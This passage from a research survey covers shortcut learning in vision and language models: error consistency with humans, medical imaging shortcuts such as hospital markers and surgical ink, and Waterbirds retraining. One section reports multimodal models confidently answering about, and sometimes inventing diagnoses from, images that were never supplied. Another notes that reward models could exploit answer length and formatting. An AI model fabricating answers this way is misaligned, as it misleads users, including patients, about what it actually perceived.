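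If two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.02/0.32, or 0.06, and they share 5 errors, compared with 4 expected by chance. If they agree on 90%, κ is 0.22/0.32, or 0.69, and they share 15 of each observer's 20 errors.

A high κ does not prove that two observers work the same way. The Clock and Pizza networks never made an error, so κ isn't defined for them. κ also doesn't depend on which wrong answer each observer gave.

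A low κ can result from a difference in accuracy alone. Suppose one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. Chance agreement is 68%. Even if the better observer errs only where the other does, they agree on at most 75% of the images, which gives a κ of 0.22.

On the images with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos found an average κ of 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people, slightly below the 0.080 of the 2012 network AlexNet. The networks were far more consistent with one another than with people. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711, although only CORnet-S has feedback connections.

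Researchers had built these images to separate shape from texture, so the low agreement with people partly repeats the earlier finding. But agreement was also close to zero on line drawings, which have almost no texture. Agreement was higher on silhouettes, where networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's.

### The gap narrows on some images

The networks in that comparison had all trained on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) included models trained on 14 million to 940 million images. They tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, rotated photographs and photographs with added noise. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most sets.

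On five of the 17 image sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and the images with conflicting cues), more accurate models also made more human-like errors. Models trained on large datasets came closest to people, and on sketches some of them agreed more with people than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, the gap between models and people remained large, and more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

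The models were more accurate than people on those 12 sets, which limits how high κ can be. A perfect model agrees with a person as often as the person is right. That is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 whatever strategy the model uses. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the models' greater accuracy.

More data does not always produce more human-like errors. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but had a low κ with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text from the web, had a much higher κ. The labels may explain the difference, since Noisy Student learned from labels another network had generated. CLIP's training method isn't enough by itself, because a ResNet-50 trained with it did poorly on altered images.

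A network can favour shape over texture, as people do, and still tolerate other changes to an image less well than people. Networks adversarially trained against small alterations had a higher shape bias than nearly all other models, and the bias rose with the strength of the training. But stronger adversarial training also made them worse at recognising images with random damage, and turning a photograph by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

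### Errors at matched difficulty

Averages over many kinds of alteration can mix easy images with nearly impossible ones. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do machines fail like humans?*, reanalysed the data from people with a common scale of difficulty. They scored each combination of alteration type and strength by how far it lowered people's accuracy. If $\bar{l}_d$ is the mean accuracy on the altered images, on a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, and $\bar{l}_u$ and $s_u$ are the mean and standard deviation for unaltered ones, the score is

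$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}.$$

Strongly blurred images and images filtered to keep only fine detail can have similar scores even though they look very different. Xu and colleagues divided the 65 combinations into four groups and left out the hardest group, in which people did no better than guessing.

Models trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, made human-like errors most consistently. On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did. On very difficult images, vision transformers erred more like people, and the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero for strong blur and noise. These families also differ in their training data, so the ranking can't be attributed to architecture alone.

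No model came close to the agreement between people. Only four people saw each combination, so the size of the gap for any one combination is uncertain, but the pattern held for nearly all the models and many kinds of alteration.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer. When contrast was low, people agreed closely on which images they could not recognise, but much less on what they mistook them for. The κ values measure only the first kind of agreement.

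### Generative classifiers and blur

An ordinary classifier turns an image directly into probabilities for the labels. A generative classifier uses a model that can produce images and chooses the label under which the given image is most plausible. In 2023 Priyank Jaini and colleagues reported that Imagen, a model that generates images from text, behaved more like people than any earlier classifier. They suggested that the cause might be its generative training or the noise added to images during that training. If generative training were the cause, this could hint that human vision also relies on an internal model of how images arise.

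Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models*, tested a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, whereas comparable models use 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. They therefore gave shrunken or blurred images to a version of CLIP, which is not generative, without retraining it.

| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
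|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP, full detail | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring alone raised CLIP's κ above Imagen's and gave CLIP the same shape bias as people, so a model can score this well without generative training. Such training may still add something, but testing that would require running Imagen on images with full detail.

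The best blurred result probably overstates the effect a little, because Wolff and colleagues chose the blur strength using the same images they used to report κ. Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human average, and κ can be higher when accuracies match. But random mistakes that lowered accuracy by the same amount would not have raised κ, so the blur must have caused errors on images that people also found hard.

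A blur about 2.5 pixels wide may have produced the highest κ because it approximates human vision at a brief glance. Vision scientists plot a curve of how much contrast a person needs to see stripes of different widths. At a brief glance, people need much more contrast to see fine stripes. The blur that best matches this curve for a 200-millisecond glance is also about 2.5 pixels wide. When Wolff and colleagues used the curve itself as a filter, κ was 0.365.

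So some of the difference in earlier experiments may have come from the detail available to each observer, not from how they used it. This explanation applies to brief glances. With more time, people see finer detail, but they also make so few errors that κ becomes unreliable.

### ClickMe and importance maps

Even a high κ doesn't show which parts of an image an observer used. Researchers have used a game called ClickMe to collect this information from people. Each player highlights the parts of an image that matter, to teach a neural network to recognise the object in it. The researchers then combine the highlights from many players into an importance map for each image.

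Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that these maps are highly consistent across players, and that the highlighted areas help people recognise an object more than areas that merely stand out. Linsley and Serre helped to develop the game.

The researchers make a comparable map for a network by calculating how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's decision, then smoothing the result. They correlate this map with the human one. The correlation at first rose as networks became more accurate on ImageNet. The best match came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. Among more accurate networks, the match became steadily worse as they relied more on backgrounds, overall image statistics and even written labels.

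Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in data from monkeys. They tested how well the activity inside a network predicts the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. On one public benchmark, the predictions improved as networks' ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

The reported trends describe the networks that matched people or monkeys best at each level of accuracy, not the average network. The peak for the human maps may be partly due to the method, because adversarial training tends to produce gradients that are easier to interpret. A standard network's map might match people less well partly because its gradients are noisier. The human maps record what players believe is important, which may differ from what they use to recognise an object at a glance.

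The maps show where an observer looks for evidence but not what the evidence is. A person and a network might both rely on a dog's nose, but the person might use its shape while the network uses a texture or a pattern too faint for anyone to see. Linsley and colleagues have trained networks to match the human maps, which suggests that the mismatch is avoidable.

These results need not conflict with the improvement in κ among models with large training sets, because the two come from different kinds of images. The importance maps come from ordinary photographs, while κ improved on sketches, silhouettes and other images that had lost much of their detail. A network could use a watermark when there is one and still tend to misclassify the same sketches that people do.

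### Cues that people ignore

Experiments with familiar objects can't separate the way people learn from what they have already learned. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) therefore taught people and networks to recognise new objects. Each object belonged to one of five categories and consisted of coloured patches that formed five straight segments. The arrangement of the segments gave the object its shape.

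In four experiments, a second cue also predicted the category: the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. People had 300 training trials, each with feedback. At intervals they took tests in which the two cues conflicted or only one was present, and guessing would score 20%.

When shape and a second cue were both perfectly reliable, people learned the shape and ignored the second cue, whether it was the patch, the segment or the patch size. Their accuracy was 20% to 24% when only the second cue was available. The networks learned something about shape in most of the experiments but relied more on the second cue.

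Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less reliable by including it in only 80% of the training images, while the second cue still predicted every label. The networks used the second cue almost exclusively. People continued to use shape, and scored 18% to 24% when they had only the patch, the segment or the patch size to guide them.

The colour of the whole object was an exception. When shape and colour were both perfect predictors, 12 of the 25 participants relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was less reliable, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. Hardly anyone learned both cues, though an ideal learner would have. Similarly, the networks in the experiments with planted cues often used only one of the perfect predictors available.

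Malhotra and colleagues removed shape to check whether it was distracting people from the other cues. The table gives people's accuracy after training with only one useful cue.

| Only useful cue | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.7% |
| Average size of patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The networks learned all four cues. New participants still scored no better than guessing on the segment and the patch when the researchers told them what to look for, showed each image for three seconds instead of one, and offered more money. These groups had only ten people each, but the results agreed with those of the earlier experiment.

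### Why the preferences differ

People could see the patches. In a pilot study, participants looked at a highlighted patch and then clicked on the same position in another image, typically missing its centre by only a quarter of a patch's width. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people were instead limited by memory and attention. To discover which segment matters, a learner has to remember five colours on each trial and compare them with the colours from earlier trials. Networks don't have this limit, and can even learn to sort random patterns that look like television static into 1,000 arbitrary categories, which is far beyond what people can do.

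Prior experience is another likely reason. Adults have spent their lives among objects whose shape usually indicates what they are. Researchers have led very young children to prefer shape by teaching them many new object categories.

But experience seems to affect people and networks differently. Malhotra and colleagues repeated their experiments with a network that preferred shape because it had first learned from the repainted ImageNet photographs. The network still switched to the second cue when that cue was the better predictor, even if they trained only the last of its 50 layers. Training on the repainted photographs can therefore give a network a human-like preference for shape that it doesn't keep on a new task.

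The comparison was somewhat unequal because the networks saw 2,000 training images as many times as needed, while people had 300 trials. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have learned the patch-size cue with much more practice. They argue that these people would still have differed from the networks, which favoured the more reliable cue from the start.

The human body also contributes to the difference. The eye's optics and the limited number of light receptors in the retina remove fine detail before it reaches the brain, and the success of blurring suggests that this loss explains part of people's preference for shape in brief glances. People also have to pick objects up, sit on them and avoid walking into them, which gives them reasons to care about shape that a network trained on labels doesn't have. None of these experiments tested whether acting on objects makes people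 prefer shape.

The networks and the people may also have been doing different tasks. Most of the networks had been trained to tell 1,000 ImageNet categories apart, including many breeds of dog, before researchers tested them on 16 everyday categories. A dog's coat is a useful clue to its breed, but a person who only has to tell dogs from chairs can ignore it.

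## Cases from medical systems, language models and benchmarks

In the experiments with new objects and planted cues, the researchers knew in advance which cues a network could use. With medical records and public benchmarks, someone has to discover the cue, often by noticing that a score changed when it should have stayed the same.

### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays work at hospitals that supplied none of their training images. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The task simulated screening, and the models were not in clinical use.

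The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is also abbreviated to AUC but differs from the precision-recall measure in the slab experiments. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for a network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai.

| Test images | AUC |
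|---|---|
| New images from NIH and Mount Sinai, mixed | 0.931 |
| New images from Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| New images from NIH only | 0.733 |
| Images from Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the mixed images than on images from either hospital alone. There it could use the hospital as a cue, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. To test how well this cue worked by itself, Zech and colleagues ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient without using the images. This ranking reached an AUC of 0.861.

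Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

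To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals mixed | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
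| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on data from the same two hospitals. This gain disappeared on images from Indiana. Unequal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals may also have made the networks worse on the Indiana images, but this is less certain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

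Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the first table occurred because the first score overstated how well the network could tell sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital, not because the network collapsed at a new one. Its AUC in Indiana was higher than its AUC within either of the hospitals it had trained on, and higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 that networks trained on a single hospital reached in Indiana. In the mixed data, a patient's hospital did help predict whether they were sick, so the failure was structural in D'Amour and colleagues' terms.

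Even a model trained for one hospital can use where an image was taken as a clue to the diagnosis. A network correctly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images in all 6,254 tests, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

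### Ink around moles

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The network estimates the probability that a skin lesion is a melanoma. Its training set contained more than 120,000 images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin.

The researchers photographed 130 lesions, first bare and then with violet surgical ink on the skin. They also cropped the images to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

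| Images | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the network's false alarms. The lesions were the same each time, so differences between patients can't explain the change. The researchers suggest that the network may have responded to ink because ink appeared mostly around melanomas in the training images.

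The network made fewer errors on cropped images than on images of unmarked skin, so cropping did more than remove the effect of the ink. Either something else around the lesion had also caused errors, or the tighter framing helped.

The AUC fell much less than the false alarms rose, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles when all of them had ink. If every lesion had ink, a clinic could reduce the false alarms by raising the score threshold for calling a lesion suspicious. That would work poorly where only some lesions have ink, because the two groups need different thresholds. The experimenters added the ink for the test, so the results don't show how many patients the device misdiagnosed in practice.

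### COVID-19 detectors and their data

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own research models in the same way to find out what such networks learn. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they eventually audited hundreds of versions, partly to allow for chance differences in training.

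The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific articles and from websites, while all 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

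Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out Spanish images and badly on the first collection. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish images to be safer training data because the positive and negative ones came from the same region. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the poor results. Simpler models did no better. The two collections might also have differed in what a positive label meant, since many infected people have normal-looking lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, but the gap remained.

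To identify the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a model's answer. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also markers labeling left and right, arrows, image edges and shoulders. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but also added and removed markers.

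These methods suggest what a model might use, and editing the images tests whether it does. In one pair of X-rays, one COVID-positive and one negative, swapping the left and right markers lowered the model's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and raised them by a factor of about a million for the negative one. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

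### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

A model can also pass a test at a new hospital by using a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' position differed similarly between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from new hospitals, so a model might use sex as a clue wherever one sex had more infections. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

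Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. The tube therefore often appears in X-rays labelled as showing the condition. A network that relied on tubes might score well at many hospitals, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

A fall in performance does not always show that a model used a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. The second set included patients from almost a year after the first set ended, and changes in the patients or the disease could lower a score without any misleading mark in the images.

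Researchers can also look for particular shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one image property. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases using only that property, the dataset contains a shortcut. The tests detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but detected neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

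### How medical testing has changed

Research practice has improved since these cases, though unevenly. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reviews 91 studies published in 2025. It reports more use of data from several centres and more testing on outside data, but continuing weaknesses in clinical comparison, calibration and reporting.

Some researchers now audit their data for shortcuts and state the audit's limits. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* includes an audit of 5,911 retinal images. One part of the audit covered only the first 400 images, and another used a random sample of 2,200. The researchers acknowledge that passing the audit doesn't rule out shortcuts in the data.

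*From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, its AUC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. These figures show that a widely used model performed poorly, but they don't show what rule led to its errors, so they aren't evidence of a shortcut.

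### Visual questions without the images

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and developers test their vision with questions about pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures and left the questions unchanged. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, on three general benchmarks and three that cover medicine or microscopy.

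A model's mirage score is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The reported average score was between 70% and 80%. In every combination of model and benchmark tested, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding the images.

Asadi and colleagues give exact figures for three of the models on three of the benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The first two columns of results show the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, first without images and then with them. The last column shows accuracy with images after Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without images.

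| Benchmark | Model | No images | Images | Images, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
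| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

Two rows don't fit the claim about every combination. Images added 39.9 points to Gemini-3-Pro's score on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA, and each gain was larger than its score without images. These figures may come from a different run than the one behind the claim. On all three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro was also the most accurate model in this table with images and the least accurate without them. It may have made more use of the images or declined to answer more often when they were missing.

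The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, contains yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 80% with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, even though it used no clues in the text. But guessing can't explain the whole result, because it would score about 20% on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, which have five options per question, and every model in the table did better than that.

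### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays without the images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of such questions. On held-out questions, the model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

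The model could not have found any disease in an X-ray, so its score must come from patterns in the questions and answers. Some may reflect real medical knowledge, such as which findings are common. Others may come from how the benchmark's makers wrote the questions and the wrong options. Asadi and colleagues don't identify all of these patterns and argue that people can't find many of them by inspection.

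The comparison with radiologists was unequal, because the text-only model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark, whereas the radiologists had to interpret the X-rays. The held-out questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the test was in-distribution. The result shows that a rule that ignores the images can pass the benchmark, but not that the leading models used such a rule.

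### A fault in the models or in the benchmarks

The text-only model's results show a fault in the benchmark. If a reader can predict the answers to a vision test from its text, a high score doesn't establish that a model can see. Training data often includes public benchmarks, which can make this problem worse. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt included the benchmark's name.

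Another experiment points to a fault in the models. Asadi and colleagues asked them 200 questions about pictures they never supplied, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray showed. The models should have pointed out that the image was missing. Instead, averaged over all categories, they answered without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this to 90–100% for most models.

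Gemini-3-Pro also invented diagnoses, including heart attacks and melanomas, when asked to interpret missing medical images, but the prompt in that test falsely stated that the user had attached an image. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat products than through the programming interfaces used for most of the tests.

These results don't show that a model ignores an image when it has one. A model that can answer from the text alone may still use the picture, and in the table, adding images raised scores by 16.7 to 39.9 points. A stronger test would pair a question with an image that contradicts what the text suggests, much as Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin.

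Removing the questions that models answered correctly without images is a rough way to repair a benchmark. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so this method would remove nearly half of a sound benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed 74% to 77% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard for the three models, because a model that repeated the answers it gave without images would get every one wrong. One of these models could therefore score below chance on the reduced set even if it sometimes used the images.

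Asadi and colleagues accept that scores on the reduced sets are meaningful only for comparing the models involved. Even that comparison is imprecise, because the models that swapped places on two of the three benchmarks were only 1.1 and 2.0 points apart on the reduced sets, or about five and ten questions.

They also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. They infer that the model works differently when it assumes there is an image. That is plausible, but the new instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

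### Finding shortcuts in text classifiers

A correlation in the training data becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated method, with four main steps, for checking whether a text classifier does this.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text.
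2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label, and repeats the test on separate examples to eliminate coincidences.
3. A screening step keeps a pattern only if the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples where the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. A second language model checks the edit, and the program confirms that the pattern has gone. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by enough, the classifier depended on the pattern.

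Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to the sentence-pair task on which McCoy and colleagues had compared 100 BERT models. The method selected ten patterns, including shared words between the sentences and negation in the second sentence. The editing test confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining.

In one of the strongest correlations in the data, the odds that the correct label was "contradiction" were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Removing this pattern had no reliable effect on either model's predictions, so searching the data for correlations would have wrongly suggested that the models relied on it.

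On film reviews, the test confirmed none of the 13 word patterns it could examine, although they predicted the label well. This is probably because words such as "great" express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. If an editor replaces one such word and keeps the review positive, the classifier still has good evidence. The negative result makes the positive ones more credible because it shows that the test does not confirm every correlation.

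The method can find only patterns that a short program can express, which excludes most differences of style or topic. An edit can also change more than the intended pattern, and when several patterns occur together, the editor removes them all. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern. People who checked 100 of the edits judged that 94 had kept the correct label.

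BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. For newer systems, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first two steps on data used to evaluate reward models, which score language models' answers. They found that length and formatting often predicted which answer people preferred. Because they did not run the later steps, their result shows that a reward model could exploit these features, but not whether any does.

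### A gender word in clinical records

Language models can also change a diagnosis in response to an irrelevant detail. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether each patient had a particular disease. They tested 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant.

Changing one gender word altered between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease, with hypertension the highest and diabetes at 35.1%. Both versions contained the same medical evidence, so whenever the two answers differed, at least one was wrong.

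How much we can learn about gender from this result depends on where the word appeared. Sakib and colleagues place it in the clinical notes when they summarize the study, but when they describe their method, they say they changed the prompt and left the notes alone. If so, some prompts would have called a patient a woman while the notes described a man, and the model may have reacted to the contradiction. A nearly undecided model may also change its answer after any small rewording. The result is good evidence that the answers were unreliable, but weaker evidence that the model had learned to diagnose men and women differently.

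### What published failures leave out

Most of these cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often models fail. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that researchers test 1,000 models and 50 of them rely on a shortcut. If journals publish 40 of those failures and only 10 of the 950 successes, 80% of the published models will be failures, although the true rate is 5%.

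Published cases can also understate how common these defects are. Developers have little reason to publicise a defect in their own product, and outsiders often can't access the model or its data. A shortcut that works at every hospital in a study, such as relying on the presence of a chest tube, may never cause the drop in performance that would lead someone to look for it.

Reviews of a whole field avoid some of this selection, but they usually rate the quality of the research rather than the rule each model learned. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a review that rated almost all of 232 COVID-19 prediction models at high or unclear risk of bias. A model from a badly designed study may still use a sound rule, so this figure doesn't show how often models learn unsound rules either.

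Studies that also report negative results are more informative. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons of performance inside and outside the training hospitals and found a significant fall in three. The small number of pneumonia cases in Indiana may have hidden further falls. Three of the four real COVID-19 collections had no shortcut based on sharpness or contrast, though they could contain other shortcuts. Each of these samples is too small and specialised to give a general rate.

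One failed model also isn't enough to tell whether training could have found a sound rule that scored equally well. The retinal-camera study addressed that question by comparing ten versions of one model, but most case studies make no such comparison. In the pneumonia experiment, a sound rule seems unable to match the score, since the AUC on the same two hospitals was 0.739 when the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia and as high as 0.899 when it did. A sound rule for COVID-19 would probably have scored lower too, because infected people whose lungs look normal are still labeled positive, and a model can identify them from a left or right marker but not from their lungs.

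RoBERTa learned the sentence-pair task from the same examples as BERT but did not depend on three of the patterns that BERT used, and it scored 74% on the HANS stress test compared with BERT's 52%. A model trained on those examples therefore doesn't have to use the three patterns. But RoBERTa had more pretraining, so its success doesn't show that BERT could have learned the same rule from those examples.

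## Interventions: making training select a different rule

Changing one part of the training procedure while keeping the data and the network the same is a cleaner test than comparing BERT with RoBERTa. If the model then follows a different rule but has about the same in-distribution score, more than one rule can achieve roughly that score. If the score falls, the cue the model stopped using may have carried information about the labels, as the surgical ink did.

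Many interventions also supply extra information, such as a few labelled exceptions. If one succeeds, it shows that the network can carry out the intended rule, but not that the original data favoured that rule.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers often test interventions on Waterbirds, a dataset for training classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. The exceptions are 184 images of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land.

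The exceptions are so few that they barely affect an average score. Researchers therefore divide the images into four groups by bird and background, and report the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. The table shows results for an invented classifier tested on 1,000 images.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
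| Waterbird on water | 250 | 245 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 972 | 97.2% |

This classifier's average accuracy is 97.2%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. A rule that used only the background would still average 95%, with a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network adds up features that earlier layers extract. A network might fail on a waterbird in a forest because the earlier layers never extracted the bird, or because the last layer gives the background too much weight. To find out which, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained ResNet-50 on several versions of the Waterbirds dataset, then tested it on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022).

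| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without exceptions did badly on ordinary images but recognised birds well once the background was replaced with grey, so it must have been extracting the bird already. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If, for example, a waterbird adds 1 point in favour of "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 2, the total is −1 and the network outputs "landbird". With a grey background, the bird's 1 point is enough for the right answer.

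Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, changes only these weights:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Collect a smaller set of images in which all the groups are equally common, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

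The table gives per cent accuracy on four standard tasks before and after this treatment. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they approximate in-distribution accuracy.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
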